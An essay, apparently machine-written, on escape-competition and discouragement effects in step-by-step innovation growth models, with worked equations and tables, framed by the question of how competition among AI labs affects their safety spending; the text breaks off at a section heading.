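# Competition between closely matched innovators: escape-competition and discouragement effects, and what they imply for safety spending at AI labs

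## Why economists ask how close rivals are

Economists who study innovation ask how competition affects the effort firms put into new products and cheaper methods of production. Older work mostly treated competition as a single quantity and asked whether more of it raised or lowered research spending. Since the late 1990s, a family of growth models has also included the technological distance between rivals. In these models, tougher competition makes firms at the same technological level innovate more, because each wants to get ahead of the other. Economists call this the escape-competition effect. Tougher competition can also make a firm that has fallen behind innovate less, because catching up becomes less profitable. This is the discouragement effect. Both effects are relevant to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, whose products often perform at similar levels and which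 must decide how much effort to put into safety.

### Schumpeter and Arrow

The older debate starts with Joseph Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), whose central passages McCraw (2008) reprints in *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition*. Schumpeter argued that changing technology makes long-range investment uncertain, so a firm will invest only if it expects to keep the winnings for a while. Patents, temporary secrecy and long contracts give it some assurance. Where these protections fail, the firm may charge high prices to recover its outlay quickly, or build spare capacity to deter entrants. At any one moment, such a firm may appear to be restricting output, but Schumpeter held that over decades these restrictions protect expansion, much as brakes allow a car to go faster. He described the resulting profits as "the prizes offered by capitalist society to the successful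 innovator". They do not last, because the next innovation wipes out the value of the previous one, a process he named creative destruction.

Schumpeter therefore rejected the textbook ideal of many small firms with no power over price. In a passage that the economist William Lazonick quotes, he called perfect competition "not only impossible but inferior". He liked to cite the record of large firms as evidence. Econlib's *Joseph Alois Schumpeter* gives his example of the Aluminum Company of America: by 1929 the inflation-adjusted price of its product had fallen to 8.8 percent of the 1890 level, while its output had risen from 30 metric tons to 103,400. The example is not decisive, because a monopolist may keep innovating out of fear of losing its position. Schumpeter himself wrote that competition from new products "disciplines before it attacks". According to Econlib, he never made clear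 whether monopoly itself spurs innovation or only the prospect of winning one, and most economists accept the second view.

*How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, restates this argument for firms in concentrated industries. It argues that market power makes a firm more confident of recouping a very large investment, and that a patent alone may not, since a rival can bring out a competing product without infringing it. McCraw stresses that Schumpeter himself disavowed policy advocacy and thought his argument did not amount to a case against regulation.

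Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares what a cost-cutting invention would be worth to two different owners. One is a monopolist that no other firm can challenge and that is the only firm able to invent. The other is an independent inventor who licenses the new method to a competitive industry and can set any royalty. Let P be the monopolist's profit with the old method and P′ its profit with the new one. If the invention cuts costs deeply enough, the inventor can set a royalty that earns all of P′. The monopolist gains only P′ − P, because it was already earning P. Economists now call this the replacement effect, since part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces its old profit.

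Arrow's reasoning is slightly different for smaller inventions. The inventor can charge licensees no more than the cost saving, because they could go back to the old method. The inventor therefore earns the saving on every unit that the competitive industry sells. A monopolist earns it on fewer units, because it holds output down to keep its price up. With constant unit costs and a straight-line demand curve, a monopolist sells half as much as a competitive industry would, so a very small cost cut is worth about half as much to the monopolist as to the inventor.

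Arrow's result has limits. The main one, which he acknowledged, is that he set aside the difficulty of keeping an invention from copiers, on which Schumpeter's case rests. He allowed that a monopoly might be better at preventing copying, but any such advantage would have to outweigh the weaker incentive to innovate that comes from existing profit. He also classed a temporary monopoly, open to newcomers with their own innovations, as closer to competition than to monopoly, so much of what Schumpeter admired falls on the competitive side of Arrow's comparison. The result also concerns only cheaper ways of making an existing good. *Product Innovation Incentives* extends the comparison to new products that sell alongside the old one, where the ranking can reverse. In one of its models, a monopolist that sells both products has more to gain than an innovator facing a rival with the old product,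 provided the new product is the better of the two.

### Incremental profit

The two arguments fit together if the incentive to innovate is measured as incremental profit, which is a firm's profit after an innovation minus its profit before it. Schumpeter's argument concerns profit after the innovation, and Arrow's concerns profit before it. Competition can lower both, so its effect on research depends on which falls further.

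Growth theory made little use of this point for some time. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2014), in *The Schumpeterian Model*, define a Schumpeterian growth model as one in which growth comes from innovations motivated by the hope of monopoly profit, and new innovations displace old ones. In most early models of this kind, only outsiders innovate. An outsider earns nothing before it innovates, so its incremental profit is the whole profit from innovating, and anything that reduces that profit discourages research. The firm already in the market does no research, for Arrow's reason. Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, objected that most innovation happens inside firms that already earn profits, in industries with several such firms. Their incentive to innovate therefore also depends on the profit they already earn.

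An example with invented figures shows the consequence. Two firms share an industry. If one has better technology, it is the leader and the other earns nothing. If their technology is equal, they split the market and each earns a profit that depends on how hard they compete on price. The table gives yearly profits in millions of dollars, first with mild price competition and then with sharp competition.

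| The firm's next step | Competition | Profit before | Profit after | Incremental profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From level with its rival to ahead | Mild | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| From level with its rival to ahead | Sharp | 8 | 80 | 72 |
| From behind to level | Mild | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| From behind to level | Sharp | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Sharper competition cuts the leader's profit from 100 to 80, which on Schumpeter's reasoning should weaken research. But it cuts the profit of two equal firms by more, from 40 to 8 each, so the reward for getting ahead rises from 60 to 72. A firm that is behind has no profit to lose, and the profit it would gain by catching up falls from 40 to 8, so its incentive weakens. The table counts only the profit from the next step. The full models also include the chance to take the lead after drawing level, so this firm's incentive falls less than the last row suggests. Even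 so, the same rise in competition increases research at a firm that is level with its rival and reduces it at a firm that is behind.

### Intensity and closeness

In these models, each industry has two firms, and technology improves in discrete steps, each of which lowers the cost of production by a fixed proportion. The technology gap is the number of steps between the two firms. When the gap is zero, the firms are tied, or neck-and-neck. Otherwise, the firm ahead is the leader and the firm behind is the laggard. A firm's pace, or innovation rate, is the probability per unit of time that its own research moves it one step ahead. At a constant pace of 0.5 a year, a firm waits two years on average for a success, though any single wait may be much shorter or longer. Firms choose their pace, and a higher one costs more.

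The intensity of competition is separate from how close the rivals are. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, define intensity, Δ, as one minus the fraction of a leader's profit that each tied firm earns. If two tied firms collude fully, each earns half of what a leader would, and Δ is 1/2. If a price war leaves them with no profit, Δ is 1. In the table above, mild competition has a Δ of 0.6, because each tied firm earns 40 and a leader earns 100, and sharp competition has a Δ of 0.9.

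Describing rivals as closely matched refers to the gap between them and leaves open how hard they compete. People easily confuse the two because in ordinary speech a "close contest" is also a fierce one. Two tied firms that quietly share a market are as close as firms can be but hardly compete. Competition can also be intense when the leader is several steps ahead, if any firm that drew level would face a price war. Neither closeness nor intensity measures the number of firms. The models always have two, so "more competition" in them means harsher terms between the same rivals, not more rivals.

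Economists often measure competition with the Lerner index, the margin of price over cost as a share of the price. A firm that spends $95 making a product and sells it for $100 has a Lerner index of 0.05. Working from company accounts, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues took each firm's operating profit, less an estimate of the cost of capital, as a share of sales. They averaged this across the firms in an industry and subtracted the result from one, so a value of 1 means perfect competition. They preferred this to market shares because many of the British firms in their sample sold abroad, so their share of the home market would have been a poor measure of the competition they faced. To measure closeness, they calculated how far each firm's total factor productivity, its output relative to all its inputs, fell short of that of the best firm in its industry. A firm at 80 when the best is at 100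 has a shortfall of 0.2.

Their model shows why the Lerner index does not cleanly isolate the intensity of competition. Suppose that one step of technology cuts unit cost by a fifth and that Δ is 1. Two tied firms then earn no margin, and the industry's measure of competition, which is one minus the average margin, is 1. If one firm moves a step ahead, it can price at its rival's cost and keep a margin of 20 percent, while the laggard earns nothing. The average margin is then 10 percent, and the measure falls to 0.9 because the gap between the firms has widened, even though Δ is the same. Averaged over time, the measure still rises whenever Δ does, so it is usable, but a thin margin in one industry at one date may reflect fierce competition, close rivals or both.

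### The step-by-step models

Models that track the gap between rivals grew out of work on research races between two firms by Harris and Vickers (1987) and Budd and colleagues (1993). Aghion, Harris and Vickers (1997), in *Competition and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, placed such races inside a model of a whole growing economy. Their central assumption is that a laggard must catch up with the leader before it can compete for the lead. Ties therefore keep recurring, and at any moment the two firms are level in some share of industries. This first version allowed a gap of at most one step, and it represented different degrees of competition by comparing a market in which firms choose how much to produce with one in which they set prices.

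The longer paper by Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, which circulated in 2000 and appeared in 2001, removed the limit on the gap between firms and replaced the comparison with a continuous measure of competition, how easily buyers switch from one firm's product to the other's. They wanted partly to reconcile Schumpeterian theory with data from the 1990s that pointed to a positive link between competition and productivity growth. In most of the cases they worked through, competition did raise growth, and in some it raised growth at first and then lowered it. They also argued that closeness matters because two tied firms both try to advance the industry's best technology, while only the leader does so when one firm is ahead. If every firm made the same effort, a tied industry would advance twice as fast. The 2005 paper by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues then derived the rise and fall formally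 and compared it with British patent data.

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt later shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025). The announcement singles out their 1992 article. Its model is of the older kind, in which outsiders replace incumbents. The prize honours the tradition that produced the step-by-step models, but it should not count as a verdict on the escape-competition effect.

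Firms in these models decide only how much to spend on moving ahead. An AI company also decides how much money, computing power, staff and time to put into reducing the risk of accidents. If tied firms try hardest to get ahead, close competition could draw researchers and computing power away from safety work. It could also attract more investment for everything the company does, including safety, or make a record of safe products one way to get ahead of a rival. Does close competition between AI companies increase or reduce their safety work?

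## How competition changes the effort of tied firms and laggards

The effect of competition on safety work depends partly on how hard firms try to get ahead, and that depends on whether they are tied, ahead or behind. The 2005 model by Aghion and colleagues covers all three positions and gives exact formulas for how fast tied firms and laggards innovate.

### Profits and research costs

Each industry has two firms that sell identical products. Buyers spend a fixed amount on each industry's output whatever its price. The model sets that amount to 1, so each profit below is a share of the industry's sales. Each innovation divides a firm's unit cost by γ, a number greater than one. If γ is 2, each innovation halves the cost.

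Firms compete on price, and buyers choose the cheaper seller (Bertrand competition). If the leader's unit cost is c, the laggard's is γc, so the laggard can profitably undercut any price above γc. Total spending is fixed at 1, so a higher price brings the leader the same revenue from fewer units. The leader therefore charges γc, the highest price it can hold, sells 1/(γc) units and spends 1/γ on making them. Its profit is π₁ = 1 − 1/γ. The laggard sells nothing and earns π₋₁ = 0.

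Two tied firms have the same cost, so in a price war they drive the price down to that cost and earn nothing. If they collude fully, they both charge γc and share π₁ equally. *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2013) explains the ceiling on the collusive price by assuming that a third firm could enter with the previous best technology. Between a price war and full collusion, each tied firm earns π₀ = (1 − Δ)π₁, where Δ is the intensity of competition. The leader has no reason to share its profit with a laggard, so π₁ is the same at every Δ.

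Tougher competition therefore lowers only the profit that firms earn while tied. A tied firm gives up that profit when it moves ahead, and a laggard gains it when it draws level.

A firm that researches at pace n pays n²/2, so doubling the pace quadruples the cost. A laggard also copies the leader for free at an imitation rate h, so it catches up at a total rate of n₋₁ + h, where n₋₁ is the pace of its own research. Tied firms have nothing to copy, and each researches at pace n₀. The gap never exceeds one step, because a laggard automatically learns the leader's old technology whenever the leader innovates again.

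Each firm chooses its research pace based only on whether it is ahead, level or behind. It takes the other firm's pace as given and maximises its expected profits over time. Tied firms can collude on prices in this model, but they always choose their research pace separately.

### The three value equations

The value of a position is a firm's expected profit from now on, after research costs and discounted at a rate r. It is V₁ for a leader, V₀ for a tied firm and V₋₁ for a laggard. Each value satisfies an asset-pricing equation, in which r times the value equals current income plus the expected change in value.

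For the leader:

rV₁ = π₁ + (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₁)

The leader earns π₁ now. The laggard catches up at a rate of n₋₁ + h, and the leader's value then drops from V₁ to V₀. The equation contains no research cost because the leader does no research, for a reason explained below.

For the laggard:

rV₋₁ = π₋₁ + (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₋₁) − n₋₁²/2

The laggard earns π₋₁, which is zero here. It catches up at the same rate, n₋₁ + h, and gains V₀ − V₋₁ when it does. Until then, it pays for its research.

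For a tied firm, with n₀′ as its rival's pace:

rV₀ = π₀ + n₀(V₁ − V₀) + n₀′(V₋₁ − V₀) − n₀²/2

A tied firm earns π₀ and pays for research. It moves ahead at rate n₀, and its rival moves ahead at rate n₀′, leaving it behind.

### How each firm chooses its pace

A tied firm that raises its pace n₀ slightly gains the increase multiplied by V₁ − V₀, the value of moving ahead. Its pace costs n₀²/2, so the increase costs n₀ times its size. The firm raises its pace until the added gain equals the added cost, which gives n₀ = V₁ − V₀. By the same reasoning, a laggard's best pace is the value of drawing level, n₋₁ = V₀ − V₋₁.

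These two results allow us to replace every difference in value with a pace. Both tied firms choose the same pace in equilibrium, so n₀′ = n₀. Subtracting the tied firm's equation from the leader's then gives:

n₀²/2 + (r + h)n₀ = π₁ − π₀

The laggard's pace has dropped out of this equation because two equal losses cancel when the tied firm's equation is subtracted from the leader's. The laggard succeeds at rate n₋₁, and the leader then loses n₀ in value, so the leader's expected loss per unit of time is n₋₁n₀. A tied firm's rival succeeds at rate n₀, and the tied firm then loses n₋₁, so its expected loss is the same. A tied firm's pace therefore depends only on its incremental profit, the discount rate and the imitation rate.

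Subtracting the laggard's equation from the tied firm's gives:

n₋₁²/2 + (r + h + n₀)n₋₁ = π₀ − π₋₁ + n₀²/2

Both are quadratic equations. With a discount rate near zero, and with π₁ − π₀ = Δπ₁, their solutions are:

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

As r approaches zero, the values grow without limit, but the differences between them converge to these finite numbers. Δ has a positive sign in the first formula, so tougher competition raises the pace of tied firms. This is the escape-competition effect. Competition affects the second formula only through n₀. A higher n₀ lowers the expression because the term subtracted at the end grows faster than the square root, so tougher competition lowers the laggard's pace. This is the discouragement effect. These two results form Proposition 1 of the 2005 paper.

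Aghion and colleagues named the fall in the laggard's pace the Schumpeterian effect. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction* (2025), Aghion called it the discouragement effect and applied it to new entrants as well as laggards.

### A worked example

Suppose γ is 2, so a leader earns π₁ = 0.5, and h is 0.3. The table shows what happens as competition moves from full collusion to a price war.

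| Intensity of competition (Δ) | Profit of each tied firm | Incremental profit from moving ahead | Pace of each tied firm | Pace of the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (full collusion) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.468 | 0.376 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.617 | 0.296 |
| 1 (price war) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.744 | 0.238 |

If the unit of time is a year, a tied firm waits a little over two years on average for a success under full collusion and about 1.3 years in a price war. The laggard's own research takes longer to succeed as competition increases, rising from 2.7 years on average to 4.2. Copying shortens the laggard's waits to about 1.5 and 1.9 years.

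Incremental profit doubles between the top and bottom rows, but the tied firms' pace rises by only 59 percent because each increase in pace costs more than the last. Imitation also weakens the response to competition a little, because a lead that others can copy is worth less. Without copying, the tied pace would rise from 0.707 to 1.

In a price war, each tied firm earns nothing and spends 0.277 on research, more than half of what a leader earns. It loses money for as long as the tie lasts, but keeps spending because it expects a lead to repay the cost. The model sets no limit on how long a firm can finance such losses. A firm that had to pay for research out of current profit could not respond to competition this way.

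### Why the laggard slows down

A laggard still does some research when Δ is 1, although drawing level would bring it no profit, because a tied firm has a chance to move ahead. A tied firm's research brings an expected gain of n₀² per unit of time, which is its pace multiplied by the value of moving ahead. The research costs n₀²/2, so the chance to move ahead is worth n₀²/2 after costs, which is the last term in the laggard's equation.

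In the example, that term rises from 0.110 to 0.277 as competition moves from collusion to a price war, while the tied profit falls from 0.25 to zero. The better chance of a lead makes up for only about two-thirds of the lost profit, so the reward for drawing level falls from 0.360 to 0.277.

Competition also makes a tie less secure. Once a laggard catches up, its rival innovates at a pace of 0.744 in a price war, compared with 0.468 under collusion, so the laggard is more likely to fall behind again soon. The smaller reward for catching up would by itself cut the laggard's pace from 0.376 to 0.301, and the rival's stronger response cuts it further, to 0.238.

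In their 2013 survey, Aghion and colleagues describe the effect of competition on laggards as "ambiguous in general". An impatient laggard cares mostly about the profit from drawing level, which competition reduces. A patient one also counts on the lead that might follow, which competition makes more attractive. In the equations above, however, the lower profit always outweighs the more attractive lead. If competition raises the tied pace by a small amount, the laggard's pace falls by that amount multiplied by (r + h + n₋₁)/(r + h + n₀ + n₋₁). This fraction is between zero and one at every discount rate, so the laggard always slows down, but by less than tied firms speed up. With a discount rate of 5 percent, for example, the tied pace rises from 0.439 to 0.709 and the laggard's falls from 0.358 to 0.216.

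Patience matters more when a firm can be many steps behind. The scientific background to the Nobel Prize (2025) describes the 2001 version of the model, which lets firms fall more than one step behind. In that version, the large gain comes when a firm is about to overtake, which is a long way off for a firm far behind. Such firms are discouraged "given sufficient time discounting".

### Why the leader does no research

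The leader chooses to do no research solely because its lead is capped at one step. If it innovates, the laggard learns its old technology at once and stays one step behind. The leader's cost falls, but so does the laggard's, which lowers the highest price the leader can charge. The leader's profit stays at 1 − 1/γ, so it would pay for research and gain nothing.

Arrow's monopolist also had a weak incentive to innovate, but it did gain the difference between its new and old profits. Here the leader gains nothing from innovating, only because the model caps its lead at one step to keep the mathematics simple. Without the cap, a leader two steps ahead could charge γ² times its own cost and earn 1 − 1/γ². With γ = 2, the second step would raise its profit from 0.5 to 0.75, so leaders can have a reason to innovate in models that allow larger gaps.

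### What the results depend on

The most important assumption is that firms sell identical products and compete on price, so a laggard earns nothing and has nothing to lose when competition increases. *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly* (Gilbert, Riis and Riis, 2017) gives profit formulas for firms whose products differ, so that a laggard keeps some customers. Its measure of competition is how easily buyers switch between products, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table applies these formulas to two firms with γ = 2, then puts the resulting profits into the two pace equations with h = 0.3 and a discount rate near zero.

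| How easily buyers switch | Leader's profit | Tied firm's profit | Laggard's profit | Tied pace | Laggard's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.333 | 0.248 | 0.234 | 0.180 |
| 0.9 | 0.394 | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.534 | 0.230 |

In this comparison, the escape-competition effect is still present, and tougher competition more than doubles the pace of tied firms. It also speeds up a laggard that is one step behind. Competition cuts the laggard's profit as well as the profit of a tied firm, so the immediate gain from drawing level hardly changes, but the chance of a lead becomes much more valuable. The result for tied firms is therefore more robust than the finding that competition discourages laggards, which relies on laggards having almost no profit to lose.

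Firms may also compete by choosing how much to produce, as in Cournot's model, and this too leaves a high-cost firm with some sales. Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and product market concentration*, modeled this kind of competition among initially equal firms racing for a single innovation. They measured competition by the number of firms and found that total research could rise, fall, or rise and then fall as firms were added, depending on how productive research was and how much the innovation cut costs. Because no firm starts behind, the model does not directly test the discouragement effect.

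The 2005 model also assumes that both firms are equally good at research, so a firm falls behind only through bad luck. Real laggards may be behind because their research is less productive. If the same pace cost a firm twice as much, it would choose half the pace for any given reward. An observer might then attribute the firm's low research effort to discouragement when the cause was its higher costs.

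Delbono and Lambertini list several "severe assumptions" behind the 2005 results, among them that no new firm can enter. They also quote the economist Richard Gilbert, who doubted that lagging firms must draw level before overtaking. The usual defence of that assumption is that some knowledge comes only from doing the research oneself, so a laggard cannot skip a stage by studying its rival's product. This defence is more plausible for production methods that depend on experience than for a discovery that anyone can read about. If a laggard could overtake in a single step, its reward would be the leader's profit, which Δ does not change. Ties would then arise only through copying, and the intensity of competition would matter much less.

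Finally, the model assumes that each firm knows how far apart the two are. In practice, a firm may not know whether it is level with a rival whose research is secret. As a rough guide, suppose that one firm is uncertain but the values of the three positions don't change. Its best pace would be an average of the tied pace and the laggard's pace, weighted by how likely it thought each position was. In the first example, a move from collusion to a price war would speed this firm up if it thought the chance of a tie was above one-third, and slow it down if it thought the chance was lower.

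All of these results concern two firms. With more than two, a laggard that catches up may have to share the profit with several leaders, but the reward for then breaking away is larger. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that the net effect on a laggard's research is uncertain. They also found that, with identical products and no copying advantage for laggards, tougher price competition between two firms reduced the industry's rate of innovation by about 10 percent, whereas adding more firms increased it.

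## How the two effects combine into an inverted U

Tougher competition speeds up innovation by tied firms and slows innovation by laggards, so its effect on innovation across the economy depends on how many industries are tied. Competition also changes that share. A tie ends when either firm innovates and a new one begins when the laggard catches up, and competition affects how soon each happens. Aghion and colleagues named this the composition effect in their 2005 paper, and it gives their curve its inverted-U shape.

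### The share of industries that are tied

Let μ₀ be the share of industries that are tied and μ₁ the share with a leader and a laggard. The two shares add up to 1. In a tied industry both firms research at pace n₀, and the tie ends at a rate of 2n₀. In an industry with a leader, only the laggard moves, at a rate of n₋₁ + h. Over time the mix settles into a steady state, in which as many industries leave the tied state each year as enter it:

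2μ₀n₀ = μ₁(n₋₁ + h)

Replacing μ₁ with 1 − μ₀ and solving gives the tied share:

μ₀ = (n₋₁ + h)/(2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

Individual industries keep switching between the two states, but the share of industries in each state stays constant. Gilbert and colleagues point out that μ₀ is also the share of time a single industry spends tied over a long period, so if μ₀ is 0.4, an industry is tied 40 percent of the time. They consider this reading more realistic for public policy, since a merger authority deals with one industry at a time.

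The aggregate innovation rate, I, is the average number of innovations per industry per year. Tied industries contribute 2n₀ each and the others n₋₁ + h each, so:

I = 2μ₀n₀ + μ₁(n₋₁ + h) = 4n₀(n₋₁ + h)/(2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

The formula is easier to understand as a cycle. An industry is tied for 1/(2n₀) years on average, then has a leader for an average of 1/(n₋₁ + h) years. Each cycle contains two innovations, one that breaks the tie and one that restores it, so the aggregate rate is 2 divided by the average cycle length. The table continues the earlier example, with γ = 2 and h = 0.3.

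| Intensity of competition (Δ) | Average length of a tie (years) | Average length of a lead (years) | Tied share | Aggregate innovation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (full collusion) | 1.07 | 1.48 | 0.42 | 0.785 |
| 0.725 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 0.33 | 0.804 |
| 1 (price war) | 0.67 | 1.86 | 0.27 | 0.790 |

As competition increases, the aggregate rate of innovation rises by only 2.4 percent and then falls by 1.7 percent. Over the same range, each tied firm's pace of innovation rises by 59 percent and the pace of a laggard's own research falls by 37 percent. These large changes nearly cancel because ties last about 0.40 years less in a price war than under collusion, while leads last about 0.38 years longer. Someone who looked only at the aggregate rate could easily miss how strongly firms respond to competition.

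### Why the curve turns down

Aghion and colleagues explain the inverted U by how much time industries spend with firms tied and how much with one firm ahead. When competition is mild, tied firms have little reason to innovate, so ties last a long time. Many industries are then tied, and tougher competition encourages research in them. When competition is fierce, firms break out of ties quickly, and the industry then stays uneven because the laggard has little reason to catch up.

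Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, in *Lessons from Schumpeterian Growth Theory*, go further and state that most industries are tied when competition is low. The inverted U does not require this, since only 42 percent of industries in the example are tied even under full collusion. With γ = 2, an inverted U and a tied majority occur together only if h is between about 0.45 and 0.47. Innovation always peaks when the tied share has fallen to one-third, which is also when a laggard's total rate of catching up equals a tied firm's innovation rate.

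The discouragement effect lowers aggregate innovation indirectly, by changing the mix of industries. If the tied share stayed at 0.42 while competition rose from full collusion to a price war, the aggregate rate would climb from 0.785 to 0.936, because tied firms would add more innovations than laggards lost. With a discount rate near zero, slightly tougher competition would raise the total at every level of competition and every imitation rate if the mix stayed the same.

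Total innovation falls only because the mix shifts towards industries with a leader, which innovate more slowly. In a price war, a tied industry produces 1.49 innovations a year and an industry with a leader produces 0.54. The fall still depends on discouraged laggards, because they make leads last longer. If laggards innovated at a constant pace, competition would shorten ties, leave the length of leads unchanged and raise innovation throughout.

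### When there is no inverted U

A laggard's total rate of catching up, n₋₁ + h, equals √(n₀² + h² + 2π₁) − n₀. The aggregate rate therefore depends on competition only through the pace of tied firms. It stops rising when the square root equals 2n₀, which gives the peak condition in Proposition 2 of the 2005 paper:

n₀ = √((h² + 2π₁)/3)

Competition can raise the tied pace only from √(h² + π₁) − h under full collusion to √(h² + 2π₁) − h in a price war. If the peak lies outside this range, the economy never reaches it. The next table keeps γ = 2 and changes only the imitation rate.

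| Imitation rate (h) | Range of the tied pace | Tied pace at the peak | Aggregate rate, full collusion | Aggregate rate, price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.614 to 0.905 | 0.580 | 0.773 | 0.717 |
| 0.3 | 0.468 to 0.744 | 0.603 | 0.785 | 0.790 |
| 0.5 | 0.366 to 0.618 | 0.645 | 0.769 | 0.860 |

When h is 0.1, tied firms research faster than the peak pace even under full collusion, so innovation only falls as competition increases, by 7 percent. When h is 0.5, tied firms do not reach the peak pace even in a price war, so innovation rises by 12 percent. An inverted U appears only when h is between about 0.14 and 0.47. A laggard that relied entirely on copying would take about seven years on average to catch up when h is 0.14 and about two years when it is 0.47.

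For other sizes of innovation, the condition is that h divided by √π₁ lies between about 0.19 and 0.66. Aghion and colleagues prove that each of the three patterns occurs for some parameter values, so the theory allows an inverted U but does not require one. They do not show that the inverted U is the most likely pattern.

Gilbert and colleagues checked the result with a different form of copying, in which a laggard can catch up only through its own research, but that research costs less. When they cut the cost by 60 percent, raising Δ from 0.6 to 0.75 increased innovation by about 5 percent, after which it levelled off and declined. The inverted U appeared only for intermediate cost reductions. Innovation rose with competition when laggards' research was almost free, and fell when laggards had no advantage. Their discount rate was 5 percent and each innovation cut unit costs by a sixth,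 so the pattern does not depend on the figures in the example above.

The inverted U in a two-firm market depends on identical products. When Gilbert and colleagues gave the two firms different products, innovation rose steadily as buyers switched more easily, and it roughly quadrupled between the mildest and sharpest competition they compared. An inverted U did appear in these simulations when they varied the number of firms. Innovation peaked at three firms with moderate switching and at five with very easy switching. Going from three firms to two cut innovation by 16 to 20 percent. A merger can therefore affect research quite differently from a price war.

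The model also assumes that one tied firm's success rules out the other's, a feature Sedgley (2023) highlights in *Step by Step Innovation without Mutually Exclusive Patenting*. If both firms could make the same advance at about the same time and both could use it, they would move forward while staying tied, and ties would be more common than the formula for μ₀ implies.

### Innovation, copying and research spending

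The aggregate innovation rate I includes copied technologies as well as new ones. In the steady state, half of all innovations come from laggards catching up. Only the other half, made by tied firms, improve the best technology in an industry. The best technology therefore improves at rate I/2, which peaks at the same level of competition as I.

The shape changes if we count only the successes of firms' own research, not copying. In the example with h = 0.3, that total barely rises at first, peaks at a Δ of about 0.56 and ends 7 percent below its peak in a price war. The peak moves to a lower Δ because more competition leaves more industries with a laggard, which makes copying more common. Patent counts might be closer to this total than to I, because a firm cannot normally patent a technology it has copied.

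In the example, average research spending per industry rises from 13.3 percent of sales under full collusion to 15.2 percent where the aggregate innovation rate peaks and 16.8 percent in a price war. Spending keeps rising after innovation starts to fall because a firm's research cost grows with the square of its pace, and competition concentrates research in tied firms that are already working fast. Spending in a price war is 26 percent higher than under full collusion, but the aggregate innovation rate is less than 1 percent higher.

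### Wider gaps and later peaks

Aghion and colleagues derive two further predictions. One, Proposition 4, is that the average technology gap widens as competition increases. The gap is either zero or one step, so its average is the share of industries with a leader. In the example, that share rises from 0.58 to 0.67 and then 0.73, because stronger competition makes tied firms break away sooner and laggards take longer to catch up.

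Both firms in the model always stay in the market, so its prediction concerns only their research decisions. The prediction may seem surprising because tough competition might also be expected to drive out the weakest firms and leave the survivors more alike, a process the model leaves out.

The peak is higher, and comes at a higher Δ, in industries where laggards copy faster (Proposition 5). Easier copying slightly slows innovation by tied firms and lets laggards catch up sooner overall. Both changes make ties more common, so competition must become more intense before the tied share falls to one-third.

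| Imitation rate (h) | Δ at the peak | Aggregate rate at the peak | Rise from full collusion to the peak | Fall from the peak to a price war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.785 | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.725 | 0.804 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.829 | 6.2% | 0.3% |

The 2005 paper also describes this prediction as a steeper inverted U in industries whose firms are closer together. That description only partly fits the example, where faster copying makes the rising side steeper but the falling side shorter and flatter. The formal proposition covers only the height and position of the peak.

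Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt argue that patent protection and competition reinforce each other, because competition cuts the profit of a tied firm while a patent protects the profit of a firm that moves ahead. If stronger patents mean slower copying, and so a lower h, the equations give the same result for tied firms. Competition raises their pace of innovation by 0.29 when h is 0.1 and by 0.25 when h is 0.5. But slower copying also leaves fewer industries tied, and tougher competition then lowers innovation in the economy as a whole.

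Propositions 4 and 5 also make closeness hard to interpret in data. Firms in an industry may often be level because copying is easy, or because competition is mild and neither firm tries hard to get ahead. Proposition 5 applies only to the first case. An economist who sorts industries by the observed gap between firms will group both kinds together, and the group's response to competition may not match the prediction for either.

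## What happens when a firm can fall many steps behind

The 2005 model caps the technology gap at one step, so a laggard is always one innovation away from a tie. In reality a firm can fall much further behind and may decide that trying to catch up costs more than it is worth. Economists studied this decision in models of patent races more than a decade before they included it in models of growth.

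### How a small lead can end a race

In a patent race, firms spend money on research until one makes a discovery and wins the patent. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied when such a race stays competitive and when one firm ends up alone, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their simplest model, a firm either pays a fixed cost per year to do research or quits for good. A firm that has been researching for longer is more likely to make the discovery in the coming year, so the state of the race is how long each firm has been researching. One firm starts before the other. The patent is valuable enough to repay one firm's research, but if both firms kept going to the end, each would expect a loss.

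The later firm then gives up immediately, however small its rival's head start. The proof works backwards from a later date. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience to expect a profit even against a rival that never quit. From then on the leader would certainly stay in, and the later firm, still expecting a loss, would have to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the later firm knows it cannot outlast the leader. It has no reason to stay for a short while either, because research loses money on average in its early stages. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the usual mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

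The laggard quits even though it might have won. Because discovery is partly luck, a firm that is only slightly behind has nearly the same chance of winning as the leader. But the laggard can never have more experience than a leader that keeps working, so it can never become the more likely winner.

The result changes if the laggard can overtake the leader, which the 1983 paper calls leapfrogging. Suppose the firms need a preliminary invention before they can work on the patentable design. The less experienced firm may get lucky and finish this first stage before its rival, which may then quit. Both firms can therefore rationally compete in the first stage, even if the patent could not repay them both for staying to the end. Depending on costs, the laggard quits at the start, competes until some date, or keeps going unless the leader finishes the first stage early. The benefit of finishing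 the first stage can also shrink over time, because a rival with enough experience no longer quits when it is overtaken.

### When giving up is rational

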